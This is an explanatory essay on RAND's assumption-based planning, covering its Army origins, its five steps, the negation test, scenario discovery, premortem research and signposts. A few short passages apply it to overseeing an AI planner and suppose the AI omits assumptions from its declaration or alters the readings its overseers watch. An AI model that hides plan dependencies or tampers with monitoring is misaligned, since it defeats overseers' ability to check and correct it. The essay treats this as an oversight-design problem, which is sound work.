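# Assumption-based planning and signposts: monitoring long plans while they are carried out

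## The method and its terms

Assumption-based planning is a method for protecting an existing plan against surprise. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute that works largely on defence and public policy, developed it for the US Army from 1987 onwards. Users first list the plan's *assumptions*, which are the claims about the future that it relies on, whether or not it states them. They then pick out the assumptions that matter most and could plausibly turn out false. For each of those, they decide what to watch, what to do to keep it true, and how to prepare in case it fails.

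### Why not approve a plan on a forecast?

Planners can often judge a week-long plan by predicting how it will turn out, but this mostly doesn't work for a twenty-year plan, because the errors accumulate. If a plan depends on ten assumptions, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. Even the 90 per cent is a guess, and often nobody can supply one. This situation is called *deep uncertainty*, meaning that the parties do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the outcomes are.

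One might still hope that judging a plan is much easier than writing one, in the way that checking a finished crossword is easier than solving it. In a small, closed world it is. Pellier and Fiorino (2004), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out the standard test from automated planning, the branch of computer science that writes programs to produce plans. (Despite the shared title, theirs is a different method from RAND's: a team of programs builds a plan by proposing conjectures and refuting them.) Each action has preconditions, facts it makes false and facts it makes true. The checker starts from a description of the world, *E*₀, and works out the state after each action *i*:

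*E*ᵢ = (*E*ᵢ₋₁ − Delᵢ) ∪ Addᵢ

Delᵢ is the set of facts that action *i* makes false, and Addᵢ is the set of facts it makes true. The plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold in the state just before that action and the goal holds in the last state.

Pellier and Fiorino's example is a taxi that has to carry a passenger, Fred, from downtown to the park in three steps: load Fred, drive, unload Fred. Checking this plan takes three look-ups, but writing it takes a search. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a thousand three-step sequences and ten billion ten-step ones, while checking a ten-step plan still means going through only ten steps. Planning programs search far more cleverly than by trying every sequence, but they do have to search. The first solution that Pellier and Fiorino print fails their own test, because Fred gets out downtown after the taxi has already driven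 to the park. This is surely a slip, since they have the right place later on, and a reader can catch it in seconds.

But the check was easy because *E*₀ was complete, the effects of every action were certain, and nobody else was going to move the taxi. None of these conditions holds for a thirty-year plan. To check that a step's preconditions will hold in year twelve, a reviewer has to forecast year twelve, just as the writer had to, and the reviewer usually knows less. Contradictions and missing steps are still easy to find, but otherwise judging a long plan may be little easier than writing one.

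Planners can save some of the effort by writing down now what each step will need and checking later whether those needs are met. In automated planning this is called *execution monitoring*, which means checking, while a plan runs, that the conditions its remaining steps need still hold. RAND's method is roughly the same idea for organisations, with more attention to what to do when a condition fails.

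These problems get worse when the planner is more capable than its reviewers, as an AI system might be. The *overseer* is the person or body with authority to approve, change or stop a plan. If the overseer could not have written the plan and cannot match the forecasts behind it, the only choices seem to be trusting the planner or refusing the plan. Assumption-based planning suggests an option in between. The AI system would submit a *declaration* with its plan, which is a written list of the assumptions the plan relies on, the warning signs for each, the levels at which to act, and the actions prepared. The overseer could then ask whether a named condition still holds, which is plausibly much easier to answer than whether the whole plan will succeed. However, a planner that is more capable than its overseer is also well placed to leave things off the list.

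### From Army 21 to a general method

In 1987, the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command was running Army 21, a long-range planning exercise on how the Army would fight up to thirty years ahead. The planners gathered data, extrapolated trends, picked the ones that seemed to matter, built a "most-likely" world from them with a few variations, and planned for that.

RAND's own people doubted this well before the Cold War ended. Ben-Horin and Schwarz (1988), in *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept*, called projections thirty to forty years out "necessarily highly speculative". They proposed that the Army estimate its needs for only the next ten to fifteen years and use the longer view to compare contrasting visions. James Dewar, a RAND mathematician, and his colleague Morlie Levin instead started from what the current plan takes for granted, which a planner can know today.

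The Berlin Wall fell two years later. In his 2002 book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar credits that event with starting a long conversation with the Army about planning. It did not prompt the method, but it certainly brought it customers. In *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, a later briefing on the Army's concept for the early twenty-first century, Dewar, Isaacson and Leed recall that extrapolating thirty years forward had seemed of "dubious merit" even in 1987, and that the Soviet collapse then created demand for an alternative. Dewar and Levin (1992) described the original Army work in *Assumption-based planning for Army 21*. A year later, Dewar, Carl Builder, William Hix and Levin published the first full account of the method.

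*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) is fairly precise about when planners can no longer rely on trends. Planning for the most likely world is sound if that world has, say, a 50 per cent chance or better of coming about. In very uncertain times its chance may be far smaller, so the plan would be for a world that probably won't arrive. Planners usually responded by planning for a "worst case" that included every known threat. Dewar and colleagues object that this lumps the dangers together, so that when one recedes, planners cannot tell which preparations to drop. They can tell if each preparation is tied to a particular assumption.

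They also distinguish uncertainty about means from uncertainty about ends. An army planning for next month knows its goals and has to choose how to reach them, but one planning for 2050 does not know what its purpose will be. Through most of the Cold War, uncertainty about ends began some twenty-five years out, since everyone was reasonably sure that the Soviet Union would remain the main threat for the next ten or twenty. After 1989 it began much nearer to the present, so a tool meant for the far future became useful for medium-term planning too.

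The Project on Defense Alternatives, a critic of US military budgets, traced a shift in defence planning from a focus on Soviet power to a focus on "uncertainty" back to RAND's work in the late 1980s. It argued that this shift kept spending high when few actual threats justified it. The criticism was aimed at a family of methods, with names such as "adaptive" and "scenario-based", but it also applies to assumption-based planning. Planners can always find another assumption that could fail, and Dewar and colleagues describe their own method as strongly averse to risk. Users therefore need a way to decide which failures are worth paying to prepare for.

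### Five steps and a dinner

Dewar introduces the steps with a small example, planning a quiet Friday dinner with a special someone on the patio of a nice restaurant.

**Step 1 is to identify the assumptions.** A plan for Friday dinner on a restaurant patio assumes that both people are free, a patio table is available, the evening will be warm and dry, the traffic will be bearable, and there is enough money in the bank. Those assumptions come to mind quickly, but it is easier to miss that the guest must like seafood, which makes up most of the menu, and not be allergic to it. This is an *implicit assumption*, one the plan relies on without stating it. The planner could check it by asking the guest when inviting them, but only after noticing the assumption.

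**Step 2 is to find the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.** A *load-bearing assumption* is one whose failure would force a significant change in the plan. (The 1993 report called these assumptions "important"; Dewar changed the term in the book.) A *vulnerable assumption* is one that some plausible event could break within the *planning horizon*, the furthest point in time that the plan considers. The definition needs this limit because every assumption is vulnerable over a long enough period. The assumption that the guest is free on Friday is load-bearing whoever the guest is. It is also very vulnerable for a first date, but it is probably pretty solid for a spouse's birthday, in which case the planner can focus on other assumptions.

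**Step 3 is to define signposts**, the warning signs for the assumptions left after step 2. If the guest says no, the planner needs a new plan. The planner gets more notice about the weather. If the forecast on Friday morning is for rain that evening, the planner should postpone or ask about a table indoors.

RAND's 1993 report defines a signpost as an "event or threshold" that gives a clear sign that an assumption has become more or less likely to break, so the word covers both the thing one watches and the level at which one worries. Walker, Rahman and Cave, writing in 2001 about public policies that adapt over time, separate the two. A *signpost* is then an event or measured quantity that someone watches because it shows whether an assumption is weakening. A *trigger* is the value of a signpost at which an action agreed in advance begins. The distinction is worth keeping because people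 can agree on a signpost and still disagree about its trigger. In the dinner example, the signpost is the forecast chance of rain, and the trigger might be 40 per cent at noon on Friday.

Both differ from the *tipping point*, the moment when changed conditions stop the current plan from meeting its objectives. In this example, it is when the rain reaches the table. A trigger that goes off at the tipping point is too late, because the table indoors will have been taken by then.

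**Step 4 is to develop shaping actions.** A *shaping action* is meant to make an assumption hold. Phoning ahead for a reservation supports the assumption that a table will be available, and checking the petrol gauge supports the assumption about arriving on time. The assumption about the weather has no shaping action because planners can't influence the weather. Occasionally planners would prefer an assumption to fail, and the shaping action is then meant to help it fail. In the 1993 example, a defending force finds that it could do more damage on a second enemy route than on the one it had planned for, so it tries to make the second route look attractive.

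**Step 5 is to develop hedging actions.** A *hedging action* is one taken now to be better prepared if an assumption fails. To find one, the planner imagines the failure and works backwards. Suppose the planner's car has been acting up. If it dies in the driveway on Friday, the planner could use a neighbour's car, so he or she talks to the neighbour today. If it dies on the road, a breakdown service could help, so the planner joins one this week. Joining the service is a hedging action because it only reduces the trouble a breakdown would cause, whereas taking the car to the mechanic is a shaping action because it makes a breakdown less likely.

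The "now" in that definition is easy to overlook. Ringing the neighbour on Friday evening, once the car has failed, is a reaction to the failure, and by then the neighbour may be out. Most preparations have some *lead time*, the time between deciding on an action and its taking effect, so membership of a breakdown service that starts next Monday is not a hedge against the car failing this Friday.

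Even if a planner does all five steps well, the evening can go wrong. Dewar's examples are a strike by the kitchen staff, a mudslide, a family emergency and a meteorite. He does not claim that anyone can foresee every failure. In the subtitle of his book, he promises fewer *avoidable* surprises, and he mainly means those that come from assumptions the planners chose to make and could have examined.

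### What depends on what

Step 2 depends on step 1, because planners must identify their assumptions before they can ask which are vulnerable. As Dewar and colleagues point out, steps 3, 4 and 5 each need only the results of steps 1 and 2. Planners can therefore do these three steps in any order, or give them to three different teams.

A signpost shows that an assumption is weakening, regardless of what anyone intends to do about it. A shaping action depends on the assumption and on how it might break. A hedging action takes some extra work because planners have to replan for a world in which the assumption has already failed, but the new plan doesn't depend on whether anyone saw the warning or tried to prevent the failure.

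Signposts may affect when to take hedging actions, though not what those actions are. A hedge that badly disrupts current work may have to wait for clear evidence that the assumption is failing. The same can hold for shaping actions. Dewar and colleagues give the example of opening diplomatic relations with Latvia to help break up the Soviet Union, which might have backfired if done before serious cracks had appeared.

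Because the later steps depend on the first two, an organisation can also stop early and still have useful results. In the Force XXI work, RAND did only steps 1 and 2 and left the rest to the Army's own planners. Step 5 takes the most work and so is the most tempting to skip, but according to the 1993 account it provides much of the protection.

### A test for finished plans

Dewar calls the method a "post-planning" tool. It does not produce a plan, and its output leaves out what to do if none of the assumptions fails, which any plan has to include. Dewar and colleagues omitted this on purpose because they thought a detailed schedule for a future in which every assumption holds discourages people from considering other futures.

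The method needs a plan that is fairly committed to some options over others, because those choices rest on the assumptions about the future that the method is meant to find. A RAND team learned this when it tried the method on the Army's ranked list of all the equipment modernisation it might want, which was drawn up at first without regard to cost. The attempt yielded almost nothing. The list covered just about anything that could happen, so the team could find only very general assumptions in it. After the Army fitted the list to a budget and the overseeing agencies adjusted it, the list reflected a much narrower view of what would matter, which gave the team something to test.

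The method does not need a plan with much detail. According to Dewar and colleagues, the deciding factor is how close the plan is to being carried out. Planning never quite finishes, as Dewar concedes by putting "post-planning" in quotation marks, but planners usually freeze their work at some point for long enough to get management's approval.

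## Identifying the assumptions that matter and could fail

### Reading a plan for its assumptions

Few organisations write down everything their plans rely on, so part of step 1 is finding the unstated assumptions. Dewar and colleagues begin with the planning documents and then interview the people who wrote them. They also read speeches, testimony and earlier studies, and listen to what people say in meetings. They prefer to work from a plan rather than from an organisation's current operations, which often mix old plans with improvised adjustments.

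Assumptions are easiest to identify when planners write "the world will be like this, therefore we will do that", but they rarely do. More often they describe what the organisation will do, and the reader has to infer what view of the world would make that sensible. This works best on statements that record a choice. An army that writes "we will stress offensive operations" has chosen them over defensive ones, presumably because it has particular expectations about future battlefields. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is much less useful, because an army would probably want good soldiers in any future.

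If the plan relies on a claim about the future, the claim goes on the list of assumptions, however sure everyone is of it. Dewar and colleagues deliberately left truth out of their definition of an assumption. People often object that an item on the list is a plain fact, but some apparent facts are estimates. Dewar and colleagues give the example "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks", a number that somebody must have estimated indirectly.

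Planners leave some assumptions unstated because they don't recognise them, and others because they suppress them. The US Army's draft doctrine of 1990 relied on the United States having at least rough parity in long-range weapons, which its writers had not recognised as an assumption. It also relied on the Army still existing as a separate service in fifteen years, which Dewar and colleagues class as a "suppressed" assumption. They take no position on whether planners should air suppressed assumptions, but want planners to review them occasionally, in private if necessary.

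A plan's writers may well deny that it has an implicit assumption, so a reviewer needs evidence from the plan itself. A reviewer arguing that the draft doctrine assumed effective long-range weapons would note each place in the documents where the concept relied on those weapons, explain how it would suffer without them, and point out that the writers never discussed what to do in that case. A reviewer can do this without the planner's help, which would be useful if the planner were an AI system with reasons to leave things out.

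### The negation test

For Army 21, the RAND team read the draft doctrine, known as AirLand Battle-Future, and then went through its findings with the people who wrote the doctrine. They agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit.

Planners use a *negation test* to find out which assumptions are load-bearing. They suppose an assumption is false and ask whether the plan would have to change significantly. One of the 23 was that the Army would fight alongside the forces of other nations. If it fought alone, its operations would stay much the same, so this assumption is not load-bearing, even though the Army had spent a great deal of money preparing for combined operations. Another was that US long-range weapons would be effective. If they were not, the concept would be in serious trouble. The test measures how much the plan depends on an assumption, which can be quite different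 from how much people care about it.

Dewar and colleagues printed nine of the 23 assumptions as a sample, and in retrospect thought only the implicit ones among the nine were arguably load-bearing. The sample is tiny and the judgement is their own, but it makes sense, because planners have already thought about the assumptions they wrote down and have probably allowed for some of them. A reviewer who checks only the assumptions listed in the plan may therefore miss the load-bearing ones.

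One weakness of the test is that it checks assumptions one at a time. In the dinner example, the plan can survive rain if there is a free table indoors, and a full dining room if the evening is dry. Neither assumption looks load-bearing alone, but if both fail there is nowhere to eat.

### Four routes to the implicit ones

Dewar describes four ways the method uncovers implicit assumptions. The most direct is to search the plan for them, as in the Army 21 work. Planners can also show their list to someone new. He suggests heading it "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which in effect challenges the reader to add one. According to Dewar, some of the most critical implicit assumptions turn up this way.

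Other assumptions come from the planning itself. Dewar imagines a company that decides to rebuild its manufacturing in a novel way because a rival is about to make the same product equally well and more cheaply. The plan relies on the delivery of unfamiliar equipment, and because it strains the company's finances, it may also rely on interest rates staying stable for three years. The company's original market study would not have mentioned either assumption, because neither mattered until the company chose this strategy. Planners can find such assumptions only by examining the finished plan.

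Finally, an organisation may have stated an assumption years ago and then forgotten it. If the plan worked, it became standard procedure, and people may no longer think to question it. Dewar therefore recommends revisiting the assumptions of plans that are succeeding.

In late 2000, Dewar's team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to rely on the economic boom continuing. He was a little surprised, but agreed that it would be prudent to consider possible downturns. The market turned before the company had properly done so. Dewar reports that a typical application finds at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. This is encouraging, but Dewar developed the method, and counting the assumptions it finds doesn't reveal how many were missed.

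### What could break an assumption

In step 2, planners identify which load-bearing assumptions are vulnerable. To do this, they need a set of possible events or conditions, which Dewar and colleagues call *elements of change*. Each must differ from conditions today, be plausible within the planning horizon, and relate to the organisation and its plans.

Planners can easily misjudge the last two conditions. Technical experts tend to underestimate how quickly things can change, so they may reject something as implausible when it is only unlikely. The Swiss watchmakers misjudged what was related to their plans. They produced the first digital watch, dismissed it as a curiosity with little to do with their trade, and lost much of the market to Japanese firms.

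Dewar and colleagues accept almost any source of ideas, including trends, historical parallels, simulations, games and gut feelings. The main thing is to ask what *could* happen, because analysts easily drift into predicting what *will*. For Army 21, they tried to prevent this with an unusual survey using the Delphi method, a RAND technique in which experts answer separately over several rounds so that no dominant person can sway the group.

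The team asked each expert to imagine waking after 30 years asleep, knowing nothing about the world except that there had been no major nuclear war. The expert had to guess the Army's roles, missions and way of fighting at that time, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. No question could depend on the answer to another.

The team needed only the questions, not the guesses. People don't ask about things they are sure have stayed the same, so each question pointed to something that an expert thought might have changed and that would matter to the Army. Withholding the intervening news also made it harder for the experts to extrapolate from current events.

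In the first round, the experts wrote their questions alone. In the second, they saw everyone's questions and each wrote a new set of ten. In the third, they ranked their own questions and explained how each one related to the Army's way of fighting. Sixteen people started and 14 finished. All of them worked at RAND, and almost half were serving officers on assignment there. This is a narrow group, and Dewar and colleagues say that outsiders are almost preferable for this part of the work.

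The team then matched the questions to the assumptions, looking for changes that would make an assumption fail. They did this by discussion, without a systematic procedure. They carried forward four assumptions, each with a main question and a secondary question that narrowed the main one.

| Assumption | Main question | Secondary question |
|---|---|---|
| The Army will keep its primary role in maintaining global stability | Is the United States still the world's policeman? | Has the United Nations acquired enough military power to enforce sanctions? |
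| The United States will have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility | Does any nation have forces that could threaten the United States or its policy? | Is there a rival superpower, such as a rearmed Japan or an emergent Brazil? |
| The new doctrine will cover most of what the Army does | Has the Army taken on more domestic missions? | Are there environmental threats severe enough to lead the United States to intervene? |
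| US long-range weapons will be effective | Have there been breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion or transport? | Do projectile weapons still dominate the battlefield? |

### Ranking by risk, and why to put it off

The first two steps can produce far too many items. Dewar and colleagues set no limit, though they are sure that 2,000 assumptions is too many. If planners have to cut the list, they should pair each assumption with each way it could fail, rank the pairs by *risk*, and drop those with the lowest risk. Risk is roughly the importance of the assumption multiplied by the probability that it fails in that way within the planning horizon.

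Dewar and colleagues advise planners to wait as long as they can before judging which failures of an assumption are most plausible. Their example is the old assumption that the Army would keep large forces in Europe. It could have failed because the threat disappeared, an enemy overran Europe, the Europeans asked the Americans to leave, American voters demanded a withdrawal, or the United States disbanded its army. In the event, the threat disappeared, which few people would have picked as the most plausible of these.

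Planners using the ranking would have discarded this assumption. If they gave it the maximum importance of 10 and put the chance of the threat disappearing at 2 per cent, its risk score would be 0.2. A minor assumption with an importance of 2 and a 30 per cent chance of failing would rank higher, with a score of 0.6.

Ranking the pairs separately can also understate the risk that an assumption will fail. If an assumption can fail in five independent ways, each with a 5 per cent chance, every pair looks fairly safe, but the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. A planner who deletes the pairs one by one could therefore drop the assumption altogether.

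Planners also shouldn't decide alone which assumptions to cut from the list. Dewar and colleagues make planners responsible for finding threats to the plan and leaders responsible for deciding how to respond. Cutting a load-bearing assumption removes some of the leaders' options, so it needs their agreement. Internal politics will probably affect the choice anyway, but an explicit list at least gives dissenters something to cite.

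### Finding the weak spots by simulation

If planners have a computer model of their plan, they can use it for part of step 2. This approach is called *scenario discovery*, and Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert gave the standard account of it in 2010. Analysts choose the uncertain inputs and a range for each, run the plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations, and mark each run as a success or a failure. An algorithm then looks for a simple region of the inputs where the failures are concentrated. In *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, Bryant (2009) presents these regions as something decision-makers can use to devise hedges.

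The usual algorithm is PRIM, the patient rule induction method. It starts with a "box" that contains every run. In each round, it cuts a thin slice off one end of one input's range, choosing the slice whose removal most raises the share of failures among the remaining runs. After enough rounds, a few limits describe the box, such as "rainfall below this and demand above that".

Analysts judge a box by two measures:

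coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

Suppose analysts simulate a port's expansion plan in 1,000 futures and it fails in 200. They find a box defined by "trade grows by less than 1 per cent a year", which contains 320 runs, 160 of them failures. Its coverage is 160/200, or 80 per cent, and its density is 160/320, or 50 per cent. Adding a second limit, "the sea rises by more than 40 centimetres", shrinks the box to 150 runs, 120 of them failures, so coverage falls to 60 per cent and density rises to 80 per cent. The smaller box gives fewer false alarms but misses more failures, so which box is better depends on how much each kind of mistake would harm the port.

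Real boxes can have a larger gap between density and coverage. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, includes an analysis modelled on Bryant and Lempert's. Of 882 runs, 89 were of interest. The first box held 45 runs, all of interest, so its density was 100 per cent. But its coverage was only 51 per cent, and describing it required limits on six inputs, which is a lot to keep in mind.

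The algorithm can also add meaningless limits. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) lists this overfitting among the algorithm's drawbacks and describes a check that Bryant and Lempert devised. For each limit, analysts calculate how likely the box would be to contain at least as many failures by chance if the limit made no difference. In the port example, suppose a third limit, on fuel prices, leaves 20 runs, 17 of them failures. This raises density from 80 to 85 per cent. But if each run had an 80 per cent chance of being a failure, 17 or more would fail about 41 per cent of the time. The increase could easily be due to chance, so the analysts should drop the fuel-price limit.

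Scenario discovery addresses the main weakness of the negation test because it varies all the inputs together, so it can find assumptions that do harm only in combination. It also shows roughly how far an input has to move before the plan fails. But it can't reveal anything about an input that nobody put into the model, so it can't replace step 1. Density is a share of the simulated runs, not a probability, and it would change if the analysts had chosen different input ranges.

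### Water for Southern California

The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California sells water wholesale to 26 local agencies, which serve about 19 million people. Much of the water comes from the Colorado River and Northern California. Groves, Bloom and colleagues (*Developing Key Indicators for Adaptive Water Planning*, 2015) tested the district's 25-year plan from 2010. They ran an enhanced version of the district's planning model many thousands of times, varying demand, climate, local water yields, conditions in the delta through which the northern water passes, and how well the district carried out its projects. They used statistical clustering to describe the futures in which the plan missed its goals, and based early-warning indicators on those descriptions.

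RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* gives detailed failure conditions for the district's 2015 plan, based on a follow-up completed in early 2020. The team created 4,848 futures by combining 101 climate futures, four projections of housing and water use, three assumptions about groundwater, two about the rules for pumping from the delta, and whether WaterFix, a large project to take water from further north, was successfully built. The plan failed in a future if, before 2035, shortages of more than 10,000 acre-feet (about 12 million cubic metres) became more frequent than one year in ten.

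The team first analysed the 2,424 futures in which WaterFix was built. The plan failed in 565 of them, or 23 per cent, and three sets of conditions accounted for many of the failures.

- **High growth.** If population grew quickly and water use per household fell slowly, the plan failed in 58 per cent of futures. It survived mainly where rainfall increased in all the supply regions.
- **Moderate growth with a warmer, slightly drier climate.** Under the district's own projection or a similar one, the plan was vulnerable if local rainfall fell by more than 1.7 per cent by 2050 and local temperatures rose by more than about 2.5 degrees Fahrenheit, unless the other source regions became much wetter. It failed in 65 per cent of these futures.
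- **Low growth with a much drier climate.** Here it took a fall in rainfall of more than 22 per cent locally and about 12 per cent in the northern source region.

A quarter of the 2,424 futures, or 606, had high growth, and 58 per cent of those, or about 350, were failures. High growth alone therefore covers roughly 62 per cent of the 565 failures. RAND reports that the moderate-growth conditions cover more than half of the rest, so together the two cover over 80 per cent.

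The moderate-growth result is probably the most useful, because the district considered that growth more likely and the fall in rainfall is only 1.7 per cent. A planner who imagined the opposite of "rainfall will stay about the same" might well have thought of a severe drought and overlooked such a small decline.

The plan also made a much simpler assumption, that WaterFix would be built, and this one has since failed. The project's sponsors withdrew its permit application after political and scientific objections, and another proposal is in development. The team had simulated futures without the project and found the plan far more vulnerable in them. Anyone could have identified this assumption without thousands of simulations by asking what would happen if WaterFix was not built.

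### How complete is the list?

Dewar and colleagues admit that planners can never know when they have found every load-bearing assumption. Each assumption stays on the list for the next planning cycle unless events overtake it, so the list becomes more complete with repetition. Dewar and colleagues also think that missing a few assumptions in one cycle matters less than neglecting the most important ones already found. This approach may suit an army that plans again every few years, but it helps little if a missed assumption fails in the first year.

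Researchers have tested several techniques that might make the list more complete. The best known is the *premortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007. The leader tells the team that the project has failed spectacularly, and each member writes down every possible reason. In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software for planners of air campaigns. Everyone assumed it would run efficiently on the laptops used in the field, until a member who had so far been silent pointed out that it would not. A premortem can uncover assumptions that nobody has listed because it starts from the failure, whereas the negation test needs an assumption to negate.

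The evidence for the premortem is thin, as *The premortem*, an online review of the research, shows. Klein cited a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as showing that imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at *correctly* identifying reasons for it. In fact, participants produced about 30 per cent more reasons, and the experimenters did not assess the quality of those reasons.

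In a larger test in 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 university students evaluate a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak under five conditions, which included a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan by about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group.

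Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence with 53 students and a plan for dealing with a security breach at a university. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task (p = 0.024). In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in groups made no significant difference.

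Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but it doesn't show that they found the right weaknesses. A 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues came closer to testing that. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo and 45 minutes to find risks, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. The plan came from a real project, so the experimenters knew which serious risks the original team had missed. Judges who did not know which technique each team had used scored the results. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they were better at finding the ones the original team had missed. This is the best evidence of those discussed here, though it covers only one project.

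The premortem may also distort the list. In *Problems with Premortems* (2021), Linnea Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer report three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in all. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but people blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck and the weather, and less on their own skill or effort. They were also no more likely to do anything to improve their results. This bias may be partly harmless for assumption-based planning, since Dewar and colleagues were mainly interested in assumptions about the world that the Army could not control. But a team might never list its own assumption that it can finish the work on time.

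Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff developed a more combative technique, *strategic assumption surfacing and testing*, for problems where rival strategies rest on conflicting assumptions. Participants set out the assumptions behind each strategy, argue over them, agree on a common set as far as they can, and build a new strategy on it. The argument stage is a form of dialectical inquiry, in which people challenge a plan by defending an alternative. This takes more work than playing devil's advocate, which only involves attacking the plan.

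It isn't clear that the extra work is worthwhile. Several field studies support dialectical inquiry, but Cosier judged their evidence inconclusive and noted other findings in which a devil's advocate did better. In a later laboratory experiment, *Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry Effects*, groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups using dialectical inquiry. The experiment compared the groups' decisions, so it doesn't show which technique brings out more hidden assumptions.

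Intelligence analysts use a technique called a *key assumptions check*, which closely resembles the first two steps of RAND's method. They write down their conclusion, list everything, stated or not, that must be true for it to hold, and then question each item. The check is one of the "structured analytic techniques" that US agencies took up widely after their failures over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that the agencies had done almost nothing to check whether these techniques improve analysis.

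Artner and colleagues at RAND reviewed 63 finished intelligence products in a pilot study. They reported that the minority that used structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes and implications than the others. In some of the products that used them, though, readers still could not see what the key assumptions were. Analysts also choose when to use a technique, and they may choose to use one on questions that need a broad answer anyway, so the techniques may not have caused the difference. Artner and colleagues proposed controlled experiments to test this, but nobody seems to have run one on the key assumptions check alone.

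## Choosing what to watch

Once planners know which assumptions could fail, they have to decide what to monitor. Almost anything can serve as a signpost, from a river gauge reading to the appointment of an economist, but many possible signposts would provide very little information, or provide it too late.

### Clear and hard to fake

Dewar and colleagues want a signpost to be a clear indication, meaning one that is both unambiguous and genuine. They expect ambiguous indications to cause more trouble than false ones.

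Dewar and colleagues' main example comes from an Army 21 workshop, where participants explored a world in which the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. An obvious sign of that world would be the UN stepping in to settle a conflict instead of the United States. One intervention proves little, though, and they think that UN intervention in three of the next four conflicts, or even in all of the next seven, would still be ambiguous. UN troops had recently gone to Croatia, but that was also doubtful evidence because the struggle was inside one country.

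The participants also looked for signs that the Army was turning towards domestic work, such as a badly worsening economy, violent unrest or a debate about national service. Despite trying hard, they found no single event that would be conclusive. Dewar and colleagues therefore treat each intervention as one piece of evidence to weigh against any contrary evidence, and somebody still has to judge what balance of evidence would be enough.

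The assumption that US long-range weapons would stay effective was easier to monitor. The Army could watch for demonstrations of technology that defeats precision guidance or stealth, and then for the first working systems. Weapons developers know roughly how long it takes to get from one to the other, so the Army could also estimate from a demonstration when the assumption would fail. But the assumption could also fail by surprise. Dewar and colleagues recall the anti-tank weapons of the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, and conclude that the Army should start some hedging actions immediately.

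A sign is genuine if nobody produces it to mislead. Armies mislead by sending false messages, and buyers by insisting that an offer is final when it isn't. Nobody would stage a peacekeeping mission to fool the US Army's planners, so such a mission is a genuine sign even though it is ambiguous. A government might well stage a weapons demonstration to fool them. Planners should prefer signposts that are hard to misrepresent, and an overseer of an AI system's plan would presumably want readings that the system cannot alter.

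Dewar and colleagues also advise planners to ignore signs that have no bearing on the assumption. If the Army is worried about becoming a force that mostly cleans up environmental disasters, it needs to know that a nuclear accident is plausible, but it doesn't need to monitor reactors. They also advise planners to decide who will monitor the relevant signs. The Army's doctrine writers are poorly placed to follow foreign technology, so an intelligence agency should probably do it.

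### The Greening of Russia

Dewar and colleagues give an example of a sharper signpost from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. They take the story from a 1991 book by Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner.

Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract natural gas from the Troll field, off Norway. The case for building it was based on the assumption that gas prices would stay where they had been for nearly ten years. That assumption depended on an informal agreement among European countries to leave no more than 35 per cent of their oil and gas markets open to the Soviet Union. If relations between the Soviet Union and NATO improved, the Europeans might drop the limit, and cheap Soviet gas could bring prices down.

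"Improving relations" is too vague to watch for, so Shell's planners worked out how relations might improve. They thought a Soviet government would need some justification for loosening its control, similar to the New Economic Policy that Lenin had used in the 1920s to calm unrest over food rationing. They wrote a scenario called the "Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union restructured its economy and politics, opened up to the West and gained free access to the European gas market. Then they listed politicians and economists who might lead such a movement, including the politician Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

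This was a good signpost because an appointment is public, has a date, and comes before the policies the adviser was hired to design. A Soviet leader also would not make one just to mislead an oil company. It was still not conclusive, since Gorbachev could have ignored the advice. The planners had also listed several people, and Dewar and colleagues' account names only the two who fit.

Shell took some hedging actions simply because the scenario was plausible. It worked harder to reduce the cost of the Troll project, avoided overinvesting in new oil fields, and refused to buy other oil companies at the high prices its competitors were paying. When the oil price fell, Shell could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. In response to another scenario, in which oil became a commodity that investors traded, Shell started designing a trading system. Such systems normally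 take years to build, and Shell's was running by the time the price collapsed. As a shaping action, Shell researched a cleaner, high-performance petrol that it hoped to sell at a higher price whatever happened to crude oil.

Shell probably owed little of this to watching Gorbachev. It took the hedging actions without waiting for any signpost, and it took the ones about oil partly because it was separately worried that OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, would fall apart. Dewar and colleagues can only presume that Shell followed its prepared response once the scenario began to come true, because Schwartz gives no details. Shell now describes its scenario thinking as "one of many inputs" to its strategy.

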